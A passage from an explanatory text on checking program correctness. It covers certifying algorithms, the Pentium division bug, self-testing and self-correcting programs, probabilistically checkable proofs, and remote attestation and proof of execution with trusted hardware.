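A programmer can also change the program so that it returns evidence with every answer. Kurt Mehlhorn and his colleagues came to this idea through LEDA, a library of programs for graphs and geometry. One of its programs decided whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. An early version returned "not planar" for some planar graphs. McConnell and colleagues recount that the developers learned of the fault when they received a graph with a planar drawing of it. The program had given users no evidence they could use to check a "not planar" answer.

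In 1930, Kazimierz Kuratowski published a proof that every non-planar graph contains at least one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines. One is five points with a line between every pair. The other is two groups of three points, with a line from each point in one group to each point in the other. A program can therefore return a drawing as evidence for every "planar" answer and one of these patterns as evidence for every "not planar" answer, and a short checker can confirm either.

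McConnell and colleagues call a method like this a certifying algorithm. For each input, it returns an output and a certificate, and a checker accepts or rejects the input, output and certificate together. It is essential that no certificate can make the checker accept a wrong output.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers gives a small example. For 30 and 21, the program returns 3, along with −2 and 3 as the certificate. The checker confirms that 3 divides both numbers and that

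−2 × 30 + 3 × 21 = 3.

Any number that divides both 30 and 21 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 3, so it can't be larger than 3. The check doesn't depend on how the program found these numbers.

Checks on certificates usually involve no random choices and so have no chance of error. But the program's author has to make it produce certificates, while Freivalds's test works on the output of any program for matrix multiplication. Certificates can also be very long. A satisfiability solver decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. If such a choice exists, it is itself a short certificate. Otherwise, the solver needs to supply a proof that every choice fails. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a solver to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

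*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* argues that much more software should be written this way, mainly because users can then rely on a small, verified checker instead of a large, unverified program. For example, the article gives a 14-line checker, with a machine-checked proof, for sorting programs that return each item's original position. Programmers can also try intricate or heavily optimized code without proving it correct, because the checker will catch any wrong results.

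The article also criticises Blum's speed rule for comparing a check with an algorithm's running time rather than with the specification. It proposes instead that producing and checking a certificate should be easier than checking the bare output. The record of original positions meets this standard, although reading a list can never be vastly quicker than sorting it. The proposal seems more useful to a working programmer than Blum's rule but is less exact, since "easier" may refer to running time or to how hard it is to get the checker right. The article's successful examples come from fields with precise specifications, such as graph algorithms, logic and compilers, so they are weaker evidence about software in general.

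### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed errors in his calculations with prime numbers. He traced them to the division circuit of Intel's new Pentium processor. Other users soon found larger errors. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382045, but the Pentium returned 1.333739068902, according to *Undocumented Corner*, a column for programmers. That answer is wrong from the fifth digit.

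A user who didn't know the right quotient could still expose this error by multiplying the computed quotient by 3,145,727. The result should be 4,195,835, apart from a tiny rounding error. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, Coe (1994) tried this with the desktop calculator program on a Pentium and got 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

The Pentium used a form of long division in base 4 and looked up each digit of the quotient in a table. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, so a negative digit could correct an earlier one that was slightly too large. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2, and later digits couldn't correct an error that large. Intel blamed a script that had left out entries when copying the table. *Intel's $475 million error*, whose author read the table from the chip under a microscope, disputes this explanation. The chip lacked 16 entries, only five of which affected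 any division, and the pattern of the missing entries suggests that Intel had calculated one of the table's boundaries with the wrong formula.

The five bad entries in the Pentium's 2,048-entry division table affected few random divisions. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, showed that a calculation could reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor had six ones in a row at certain positions in its binary form. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, put the rate at about one error in 9 billion random divisions in double precision, the 64-bit format that most scientific programs use.

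At that rate, a million random tests would have had only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding the fault. A tester would have needed about 27 billion for a 95 percent chance. That was feasible. A Pentium took about 75 minutes to do 9 billion divisions, so 27 billion would have taken less than four hours, plus the time to check the answers. Coe quotes a user, Andreas Kaiser, who tried about 25 billion random numbers and listed 23 that the Pentium divided wrongly. Random testing on this scale would probably have found the bug soon after Intel had working chips. It would have been much harder before then, because engineers had to simulate the circuit in software.

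Tests chosen by hand were likely to miss the fault for a different reason. Pratt points out that engineers who believe a table entry is unreachable won't try to write a test that reaches it. Edelman describes a better method by William Kahan, a specialist in computer arithmetic, which concentrates tests on inputs near the table's boundaries. This is boundary-value analysis again, but it requires knowing how the chip divides.

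Intel estimated that an average user would encounter the bug once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested that customers could encounter it every few days. Notebook Archive's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) supports the view that it was rare in technical computing. The makers of Mathematica, a technical computing program, had found no natural occurrence of the bug in the large set of tests they ran on every version.

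Pratt showed how much the failure rate depends on the inputs. He built up a collection of numbers by random arithmetic, starting from 1, and found 12 faulty divisions in about 50 million, a rate roughly 2,000 times higher than for random inputs. He also subtracted a millionth from whole numbers below 100. About one in 400 divisions between the resulting numbers had a relative error of at least one in a million. For example, 4.999999 divided by 14.999999 should give 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329. His examples were artificial, but they show that neither company could calculate a reliable failure rate without knowing which numbers its customers would divide.

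A user who multiplies back after every division doesn't need to estimate how rare the faulty inputs are, because the check catches a serious error the first time it happens. It takes only a multiplication and a comparison. Intel had found the fault in its own tests in May 1994 but considered it trivial. It eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

### Building checks into machines

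After the recall, Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed that processors check their own multiplications and divisions for as long as they are in use. Such checks would catch errors from any cause, including physical faults that develop after a chip leaves the factory. Blum and Wasserman also specified correctors, which replace a wrong result with a right one. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler's software remedy for the Pentium illustrates the idea. When a divisor was at risk, their program multiplied the dividend and divisor by the same constant before dividing, which leaves the quotient unchanged but avoids the bad entries. Computer scientists had already developed a general theory of such self-correction.

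The checker needs a tolerance when it multiplies back, because computers round most fractions. A calculator with eight decimal places gives 0.33333333 for 1 divided by 3, and multiplying that by 3 gives 0.99999999. In double precision, a correct division followed by a multiplication is off by at most about 2 parts in 10¹⁶, so the tolerance can be just above that. A looser tolerance would have missed many of the Pentium's errors, which ranged from the fifth digit to the last. By Pratt's counts, a tolerance of one part in a billion would have missed more than half of the kinds of error that affect double-precision results.

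Choosing a tolerance is harder for long calculations because rounding errors build up. If the tolerance is too tight, the checker rejects good results, and if it is too loose, the checker accepts bad ones. Blum's definition must also be changed so that a checker for approximate results accepts outputs very close to the true answer, rejects those far from it, and may do either for outputs in between.

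A control system may also have no time to generate random numbers while it runs. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum (1997) proposed stored randomness, in which random numbers are generated and processed beforehand and used for many checks. They applied this to linear transformations such as the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Such a transformation multiplies each input column *x* by a fixed matrix *A* to produce an output *y*. Before the system starts, an engineer can pick a random row *r*, compute *s* = *rA*, and store both. For each new input, the checker compares *ry* with *sx*. If *y* is correct, they agree apart from rounding, because *r*(*Ax*) = (*rA*)*x*. For a signal of 1,024 numbers, the comparison takes 2,048 multiplications, while the standard fast method of computing the Fourier transform takes about 5,000.

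Reusing the same *r* weakens the check. If an error leaves *ry* unchanged, the check will miss it every time it recurs, and a hostile programmer who learned *r* could produce such errors on purpose. A stored *r* therefore works better against accidental faults than against deliberate deception.

Even reading the whole output may take too long for some users. Kumar, Rubinfeld and Viswanathan (1999) designed spot-checkers for sorting and other problems, which take much less time than reading the input and output. But these checkers establish only that an output is reasonably correct, so a list with a single item out of place may pass.

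### What the check depends on

A user who relies on a checker has to trust it. A faulty checker may pass a wrong output, but only if the program and the checker both fail on the same input. A checker is usually much shorter than the program, so proving it correct is more realistic. But it also runs on a machine that may make mistakes. Checking a Pentium's division by multiplying back worked because the chip's multiplication circuit was sound. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that some checkers rely on automated theorem provers, which can have bugs too, and suggests running the same certificate through several provers.

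Even a perfect checker, like a proof, can't reveal a mistake in the specification. It would have certified every number from a generator that followed the suspect Dual_EC_DRBG standard.

For many important problems, nobody has found a fast checker. A delivery company can easily measure the route that a planning program returns, but there is no known quick way to confirm that it is the shortest. For satisfiability, a checker can confirm a "yes" by using the program to settle one variable at a time, as in the graph checker. But the known methods of confirming a "no" require questioning a partner that can solve harder problems, such as counting how many choices make a formula true. A satisfiability program can't necessarily do this, and whether satisfiability has a checker in Blum's sense remains an open question. Micali showed in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that if a certain kind of short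 proof exists, programs for satisfiability and equally hard problems are checkable in a cryptographic sense, meaning that a program could get a wrong answer accepted only by doing an infeasible amount of computation.

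## Extending correctness from most inputs to every input

A checker in Blum's sense can warn a user that an output is wrong, but it doesn't give her the right one. Random testing can show that a program is right on most inputs, but the input she needs may be one of the exceptions. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get the right answer even for such an input in many numerical problems. The user first tests that the program is right on most inputs, then uses its answers on random inputs to compute the answer she needs. Richard Lipton developed a similar method for polynomials at about the same time.

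### Recovering an answer from other inputs

Suppose a program *P* should multiply a number by 7 and return the remainder after division by 20. Its inputs run from 0 to 19, and larger numbers wrap around, so 20 becomes 0 and 21 becomes 1. *P* is right on 19 of the 20 inputs, but for 13 it returns 12 instead of 11.

A user who needs the answer for 13 gains nothing by running *P* on 13 again. Instead, she picks a random number *r*, runs *P* on 13 + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. If *r* is 9, then 13 + 9 wraps round to 2. *P* returns 14 for 2 and 3 for 9, and 14 − 3 is 11, the correct answer. This works because the correct function *f* is linear, meaning that

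*f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

for all *x* and *y*. The subtraction goes wrong only if *r* is 0 or 13, because only then does she run *P* on the faulty input. That is two of the 20 possible values, or 10 percent.

The same reasoning applies to any linear function and any pattern of faults. Let *P* be wrong on a share ε of inputs. Since *r* is random, *P* is wrong on *r* with probability ε. Adding a fixed *x* to a random *r* gives another random number, so *P* is also wrong on *x* + *r* with probability ε. The two inputs are related to each other, but the chance that *P* is wrong on at least one of them is still at most 2ε. The user treats each result as a vote, repeats the procedure with a fresh *r* each time, and takes the most common result:

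*f*(*x*) = majority of *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).

With ε = 5 percent, each vote is wrong with probability at most 10 percent. The most common of 5 votes is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. With 21 votes, which take 42 runs of *P*, the result can be wrong only if at least 11 votes are wrong, and the chance of that is about one in 740,000. The same calculation applies to 300-digit numbers, which are too many for a user to test one by one, as she could with the 20 inputs in the example.

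A procedure like this, called a self-corrector, uses a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input, with a small chance of error. It also removes probably the hardest condition on the 3/*n* bound from random testing, which is that the test inputs must resemble those in real use. A self-corrector runs the program only on random inputs, so only the failure rate on random inputs matters. Even if the program's author has planted a wrong answer for one particular input, the corrector will almost never run the program on that input. But a program that keeps a record of earlier runs can defeat a self-corrector, just as it can defeat some checkers.

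### Testing without known answers

Self-correction works only if the program is right on most inputs. Checking this on a random sample of inputs would require a test oracle to supply the correct answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed self-testers, which use only the program and simpler operations, such as addition, to estimate how often the program is wrong. A self-tester must pass programs that are wrong on very few inputs and fail programs that are wrong on too many, with a small chance of error in each case. It may pass or fail programs in between.

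Their best-known test checks whether a program *P* behaves like a linear function. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs *P* on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks whether *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) equals *P*(*x* + *y*). A correct program for a linear function always passes.

A high pass rate doesn't guarantee that a program is correct on most inputs. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, describes a function that rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3. The test checks whether the outputs for two numbers add up to the output for their sum, and the function passes for 7 of every 9 pairs. It fails only if both numbers are one above a multiple of 3 or both are one below. For example, 4 + 4 is 8, but the function turns 4 into 3 and 8 into 9, and 3 + 3 isn't 9. Yet the function agrees with the closest linear function on only a third of inputs.

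No function can pass the test much more often than the rounding function without being close to linear. Let ρ be the share of pairs that fail the test. *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) proves that if ρ is below 1/6, *P* agrees with some linear function on at least a 1 − 2ρ share of inputs. If 1 percent of pairs fail, for example, *P* matches a linear function on at least 98 percent of inputs. According to Bellare and colleagues, any function that differs from every linear function on at least a quarter of inputs must fail for at least 2/9 of pairs, which is the rounding function's failure rate.

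The proof uses the same votes as the self-corrector. Let *g*(*x*) be the most common value of *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*) over all *r*. Goldreich shows that *g* is linear and close to *P*.

The function *g* is close to *P*. On any input where they differ, at least half the votes disagree with *P*, and each such vote corresponds to a pair that fails the test. So if *g* and *P* differed on more than 2ρ of inputs, more than ρ of all pairs would fail.

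The next step is to show that the winning vote wins by a wide margin on every input, including those where *P* is wrong. Pick two random numbers, *r* and *s*. Their votes on *x* are the same whenever

*P*(*r*) + *P*(*s* − *r*) = *P*(*s*) and *P*(*x* + *r*) + *P*(*s* − *r*) = *P*(*x* + *s*).

Each equation is the linearity test on a random pair, so each fails with probability ρ. Two random votes therefore agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ, so the most common vote must make up at least a 1 − 2ρ fraction of all votes.

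Now take any *x* and *y* and pick a random *r*. By the previous step, each of these equations is false with probability at most 2ρ:

*g*(*x*) = *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*)

*g*(*y*) = *P*(*r*) − *P*(*r* − *y*)

*g*(*x* + *y*) = *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r* − *y*)

Since ρ is below 1/6, the three probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one value of *r* makes all three equations true. For that *r*, adding the first two equations gives *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) = *g*(*x* + *y*). This holds for every *x* and *y*, so *g* is linear.

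But *g* may be the wrong linear function. For example, a program that always returns 0 passes every linearity test. The tester also checks that the output changes by the right amount when the input goes up by 1, which is 7 in the example above. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes a self-tester for a program that multiplies two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a third. It passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails those that are wrong on more than 1 in 16. To limit its chance of error to one in a million, it runs about 17,500 linearity tests and 490 tests of neighbouring inputs. The self-corrector then splits both factors at random, so each vote requires four runs of the program, and it needs 166 votes to reach the same confidence.

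These figures don't depend on how many possible inputs there are. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2015) shows the same for multiplying whole numbers by a constant. If a program is wrong on an eighth of inputs, about 800 rounds of the paper's test have at least a three in four chance of detecting it, however long the numbers are.

### Testing first, then checking

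A user with a self-tester and a self-corrector can also build a checker. She tests the program, computes the corrected answer for her input, and compares it with the program's output. Suppose that output is wrong. If the program is wrong on too many inputs, it will probably fail the test. Otherwise, the corrected answer is probably right and so will differ from the output.

Kompella and Adleman use a similar two-stage design in their checker for programs that compute the remainder when *aᵇ* is divided by *m*. The final check, which adds a random exponent to *b*, is reliable only if the program is right for at least five-sixths of exponents. Testing this directly on long exponents would take more work than the original calculation.

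They start with exponents so short that the checker can easily compute the right answers, and then double the length at each stage. An exponent *e* with 2*s* bits consists of a top half *h* and a bottom half *l*, each with *s* bits. If *t* = 2ˢ, then *e* = *ht* + *l*, so

*aᵉ* = (*aʰ*)ᵗ × *aˡ*.

For example, 13 is 1101 in binary. Its halves are 11 and 01, so *h* = 3, *l* = 1 and *t* = 4, which gives *a*¹³ = (*a*³)⁴ × *a*. The checker can run the program to get *aʰ* and *aˡ* because it has already tested exponents of that length. It tests the step of raising a number to the power *t* in the same gradual way.

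An exponent that starts at one bit reaches 2,048 bits after its length doubles 11 times, and 4,096 bits after 12. An exponent *b* has about log *b* bits, so the number of doublings is about log log *b*. For a given level of confidence, the number of times the checker runs the program grows at the same rate.

The checker could avoid these stages if it could make exponents wrap round, as the inputs did in the multiplication example. The powers of *a* eventually repeat, but for the numbers used in RSA encryption, finding out when they repeat would be enough to break the encryption. This is not a problem when the factors of *m* are known, and for that case Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found checkers that run the program a constant number of times. Kompella and Adleman show that a constant number of runs would also be enough for RSA if an unproved hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is, roughly, that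 a function satisfying *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) for enough pairs must match a true exponential on most inputs.

A user who always works with the same *m* can do the testing stage once, in advance. The number of runs needed for each later check then doesn't grow with the exponent, but by Kompella and Adleman's formula it is still more than a thousand for an error chance of one in a million.

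### The identity that makes it possible

Self-correction requires an easy way to compute the answer on any input from the answers on other inputs that each look random. This property is called random self-reducibility. Multiplication of whole numbers, remainders and matrices has it, because a user can split the factors into random parts and add up the partial products.

Lipton's self-corrector works for polynomials of low degree. For example, every polynomial of degree 2 satisfies

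*f*(*x*) = 3*f*(*x* + *r*) − 3*f*(*x* + 2*r*) + *f*(*x* + 3*r*).

If *f*(*x*) = *x*², *x* = 5 and *r* = 2, the right-hand side is 147 − 243 + 121 = 25, which is 5². Each vote now takes three runs of the program, so it is wrong with probability at most 3ε. A polynomial of degree *d* takes *d* + 1 runs, so the program has to be more accurate as the degree rises.

Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, applies this to the permanent, which is calculated from a square matrix like the determinant but without any minus signs. For a matrix with 100 rows and columns, the permanent is a polynomial of degree 100, and each vote takes 101 runs. Suppose a fast program, using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, were right for all but one in a thousand such matrices. Each vote would be wrong at most about 10 percent of the time, so a self-corrector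 could quickly compute the permanent of any matrix. Computer scientists know of no fast method that works for all matrices. If none exists, no fast program can be right on nearly all of them either.

Identities that don't involve arithmetic can work too. Shuffling a list doesn't change how it should look once sorted, so a user could shuffle her list before running TimSort. The shuffled list would be very unlikely to contain the carefully arranged stretches that made TimSort crash. Shuffling protects her only if the program is right for most orderings of her items. It wouldn't help with Bloch's binary search, which failed because of the length of the list.

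Without such an identity, being right on most inputs doesn't guarantee that a program is right on a particular input. Suppose a telephone directory has the right number for 95 percent of people. If Ann's entry is wrong, nobody can work out her number from the other entries. The same limit applies to self-correction for models with learned weights.

Random self-reducibility is enough for self-correction, but it may not be necessary. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994), in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility*, report that every self-corrector known at the time used some form of random self-reducibility. They also show that, under an unproved assumption about very long computations, some function has a self-corrector that chooses all its inputs in advance but no random self-reduction that does so. So a function without a known identity might still have a self-corrector,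 but nobody had a practical way to find one.

Rounding makes both testing and correction harder. When a program's outputs are approximate, the corrector's votes will rarely match exactly, so it takes the median instead of the most common value. The linearity test must also allow a small difference between *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) and *P*(*x* + *y*). In *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, Magniez explains that a fixed allowance works, but if the allowance grows in proportion to the inputs, a function can pass the test on every pair and still be far from every linear function. Magniez solves this by multiplying small inputs by a power of 2 before testing them, which makes their errors large enough to detect.

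### Error-correcting codes and proofs

Self-testing and self-correction are closely related to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. A program's outputs for every possible input can be written as one long list. Trevisan explains that self-testing amounts to detecting errors in this list, and self-correction to repairing them, while reading only a few entries.

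For linear functions that take a string of bits and output a single bit, the correct lists form the Hadamard code. A 20-bit message becomes a list of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million. The lists for any two different messages differ in exactly half their places, so a list with fewer than a quarter of its bits wrong still identifies one message. A receiver can recover any bit of the correct list by reading random pairs of bits and taking a majority vote, as the self-corrector does. The disadvantage is that the list is far longer than the message.

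The linearity test also helped start property testing, the study of how to examine only a small part of a large object and tell whether the object has some property or is far from having it. Researchers later extended the approach to properties of graphs.

A reader normally has to check every line of a proof, because a single mistake can invalidate it. In the late 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists found a way to rewrite proofs as probabilistically checkable proofs, in which any proof of a false statement contains errors almost everywhere. Bellare and colleagues describe verifiers that read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is, and reject a proof of a false statement half the time. Repeating the check makes the chance of accepting such a proof as small as the reader likes. The rewritten proof includes long lists that should be codewords, and the verifier uses the linearity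 test to check that they are close to codewords.

These proofs unexpectedly helped show that some optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. One example is finding values for the variables in a logical formula that satisfy as many of its conditions as possible. No fast method can guarantee an approximation beyond a certain accuracy unless there are also fast methods for satisfiability and all equally hard problems.

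Babai, Fortnow and colleagues applied similar ideas to checking computations in general, citing Blum's work as their motivation. In their method, the encoding of the proof supplies the redundancy, so the problem itself doesn't need to have an identity. But someone has to produce the encoded proof along with the result, so a user who can only submit inputs to an existing program and read its outputs can't use the method.

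## Proving by cryptographic challenge which program is running

Remote attestation lets a user identify the program on a distant machine without running it on test inputs. She requests a report of the software the machine has loaded, and hardware that the machine's operator shouldn't be able to alter signs the report. This method can distinguish two correct sorting routines, which comparing outputs can't do.

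### The exchange, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a rented server, but only if the server is running a program the hospital has approved. The company that operates the server could have installed any program. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet's main standards body, would call the server the attester. It would call the hospital the verifier, because the hospital judges the server's evidence.

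The exchange relies on two cryptographic tools. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The server also needs hardware that its operator doesn't control. Many processors now contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents even the operating system can't read or change. The manufacturer gives the processor a private key for signing statements about that area, and publishes what a verifier needs to check the signatures.

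The hospital begins by sending a nonce, a fresh random number. The hardware hashes the code in the isolated area, or retrieves the hash it made when the code was loading. It then signs the hash and the nonce together:

reply = Sign(private key, hash of code, nonce).

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) says the verifier must check that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, that the hash matches a reference value the verifier trusts, and that the nonce is fresh.

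Each check stops a different deception. The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old reply. If the operator ran the approved program on Monday, saved the signed reply and installed another program on Tuesday, Monday's reply would still have a valid signature and the right hash. But it would contain Monday's nonce, and a random 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of matching a particular earlier one. The signature stops the operator from forging a new reply with the approved hash and Tuesday's nonce, because that would require the private key. Comparing the signed hash with the reference value detects a substituted program. A valid signature alone can't do this, because genuine hardware will sign a truthful statement about any program, including a malicious one.

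The hashing has to happen outside the program, because a dishonest program would report the approved hash instead of its own. For a whole computer, this takes several stages. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system before starting it. If someone has altered the bootloader to report a false hash for that core, the bootloader's own hash won't match the approved one.

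The hospital also needs a source for its reference value. If the program is open source, the hospital can build it and compute the hash itself. Otherwise it has to accept the hash the supplier publishes, and a match shows only that the server has the supplier's official version.

A weak hash function would undermine the comparison. In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues pointed out that the security chips of the time used SHA-1, for which researchers had found a way to construct two files with the same hash. An attacker could have prepared a harmless and a harmful version of a program with the same hash, gotten the harmless one approved, and installed the harmful one. Fixing the problem meant replacing the chips, because the hash function was built into the hardware. Newer systems use stronger hash functions.

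The reply must also come from the right machine. The operator could forward the hospital's nonce to a second server that runs the approved program, return that server's signed reply, and then collect the patient records on the first server. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between the evidence and the environment it describes. In one common method, the approved program creates a pair of encryption keys and has the hardware sign the public key along with the hash and the nonce. The hospital encrypts the records with that key, so only the approved program can read them.

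### A checksum against the clock

Cheap sensors and older computers may have no trusted hardware. SWATT, a 2004 scheme for small devices, replaced the private key with a time limit. The verifier sends the device a random number, which determines a scrambled order for reading its memory. The device combines the bytes it reads into a checksum and returns it. The verifier computes the correct checksum from her own copy of what the memory should contain, and measures how long the reply takes.

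A device with altered software could keep the original bytes elsewhere and substitute them whenever the checksum reads a changed position. The order of the reads is unpredictable, so the device has to check each address before reading it. Suppose a device has 16,384 bytes of memory and must make 160,000 reads at 20 clock cycles each. At four million cycles per second, an unaltered device takes 0.8 seconds. If the check adds two cycles to each read, the altered device takes 0.88 seconds. An altered device that skips the check will almost certainly return a wrong checksum, since the chance that 160,000 random reads all miss a particular changed byte is about 1 in 17,000.

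Pioneer applied the idea to a full-sized computer with an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor. The verifier sends a nonce and starts a clock. A short function on the untrusted computer computes a checksum over its own instructions. If the right checksum arrives in time, the verifier concludes that the function is unaltered and that no other software is interfering with it. The function then hashes the program being checked together with the nonce, returns the hash, and starts the program. Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to build a detector for rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide inside the operating system. The detector found every publicly known rootkit for version 2.6 of the Linux kernel.

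The method works only if the verifier knows the exact processor model, its clock speed and the delay in reading its memory. The computer must also be unable to contact a faster machine, which could compute the checksum on its behalf. Seshadri and colleagues suggested connecting the computer directly to the verifier by cable, or configuring the local network so that the computer can send messages only to the verifier. Finally, the checksum code must be the fastest possible, because an attacker who found a faster version could use the time saved to cheat. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledged that proving that no faster version exists was an open problem.

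Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, attacked schemes that rely on tight time limits or on leaving no free memory for malicious code. One attack used return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the legitimate program to do something its author never intended, so the attacker adds few instructions that a checksum could detect. Another compressed the legitimate program to make room for malicious code and decompressed it as the checksum needed it. The researchers carried out all their attacks on commercial sensors, including some designed specifically against SWATT and a related family of schemes, and argued that the weaknesses would be hard to fix. Some designers of these schemes disputed parts of the criticism.

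Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi note in *Conqueror* that researchers found ways to defeat Pioneer, and that its design does not account for attackers who control a hypervisor, the software that runs whole operating systems as guests. Timed checksums may still be useful for checking a known device connected directly by cable. They are a poor fit for the hospital's rented server because the operator chooses the hardware and varying network delays could hide the extra time that cheating takes.

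### Comparing attestation with a known-answer test

Attestation resembles a known-answer test, since in both the tester sends a challenge and compares the reply with an expected value, but a program can pass one and fail the other. For example, the program that should multiply a number by 7 and wrap round at 20 returns 12 instead of 11 for the input 13. Its supplier might publish known answers for the inputs 1 to 5, which are 7, 14, 1, 8 and 15. Someone could then replace the program with a lookup table that stores those five answers and returns 0 for every other input. The table would pass all five tests, even though it returns 0 instead of 2 for the input 6. Attestation would expose the swap because the table's hash differs from the program's. However, the original program would pass attestation even though it returns the wrong answer for 13.

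| | Known-answer test | Attestation with trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester challenges | The program, by giving it an input | The hardware under the program, by sending a nonce |
| What she compares | The output with an answer worked out in advance | The signed hash with a reference value, and the returned nonce with the one she sent |
| Secret or root of trust | No secret in the machine, but a trustworthy source of answers | A private key in the hardware, and trust in its manufacturer |
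| What a pass proves | The reply was right for that input | Genuine hardware loaded that exact program |
| What can still pass | A lookup table, or any other program that is right on the tested inputs | A program with errors, or one that an attacker took over after it loaded |

A nonce only has to be new, because the hardware signs any number in the same way. But the tester must know the correct answer for a test input, and the input must also be unpredictable if she suspects cheating.

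Attestation can also reject a correct program. A table with the correct answers for all 20 inputs would do the job, but its hash would not match the reference value. Fixing a bug also changes a program's hash, so verifiers have to update their reference values whenever a supplier releases a fix.

Testing and attestation work well together. The 3/*n* bound on a program's failure rate holds only if the program doesn't change after testing. A tester can run 3,000 tests on one copy, record its hash, and use attestation to confirm that a thousand servers have the same program. The bound of about 0.1 percent then applies to all of them, provided the machines work properly and receive inputs like those in the test. But attestation wouldn't have caught Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars carried the same software on the road as in the laboratory.

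### Linking the loaded code to an output

A fresh nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed hash may be old. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) gives the example of a bootloader, whose recorded hash normally changes only when someone updates the bootloader. A server could therefore sign a reply today that contains a hash recorded weeks ago. If an attacker has since used a bug to take control of the running program, the hash will still match what was originally loaded. Ordinary attestation also doesn't link the program to a particular output, so an operator could honestly attest the approved program and then return results produced elsewhere.

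*The aegis Processor Architecture for Tamper-Evident and Tamper-Resistant Processing*, by Suh, Clarke and colleagues, proposed a processor that signs a program's hash together with any message the program sends. One intended use was renting computing power on other people's machines. Projects that used volunteers' computers needed a lot of extra computation to check results, because some volunteers might cheat. With this processor, a customer could trust that a result came from her program without repeating the work.

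The signature is meaningful only if the processor protects the whole run. The processor hashes the program's code and initial data at the start. When the operating system pauses the program to run another, the processor saves the program's internal state and later restores it unchanged. It also checks that values read from outside memory are the last ones the program stored there. In simulations, this slowed programs by less than 10 percent in most cases. Suh and colleagues promised that the code would process data "correctly", but explained in a footnote that they meant it would be free from tampering and could still have bugs.

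The modern name for such evidence is proof of execution. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, describe the general protocol. The verifier sends a nonce, names the function she wants the machine to run, and may supply an input. Trusted hardware monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes. Only after the function has finished does the hardware sign the function's code, the input, the output and the nonce together:

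proof = Sign(private key, code, input, output, nonce).

If anyone changes the output afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The verifier can also tell if the machine used different code or a different input, or sent her the proof of an earlier run. But if the code is the faulty multiplication program and the input is 13, the hardware will produce a valid proof that the output was 12.

Kiri and colleagues built such a system, VECODI, for neural networks on cheap microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and household devices. Malware on a camera, for instance, could produce a fake result for an image that the network never processed. The protected part of such a chip has only tens of kilobytes of memory, which is too little for most networks, so VECODI runs the network in ordinary memory and locks that memory against other software. The protected part checks the code and weights,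 turns off interrupts so that nothing else can run, and starts the network. When the network finishes, the protected part erases the working memory and signs the result.

VECODI uses a counter instead of a nonce. The user signs each request, which includes a number higher than the last, and the device rejects any number it has already used. The device's signature covers this number, the code, the model's identifier, any public settings and the output. These steps added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 percent, to a run on the test board.

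The proof rules out a result that malware invented, or that came from another device, another model or an unfinished run. It doesn't include the camera image, which may be private, so the verifier learns that the approved code read the camera but not what was in front of it, which could have been a photograph. Kiri and colleagues also warn that they can't guarantee the result if the inference code has a security flaw.

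### Hashing a model's weights

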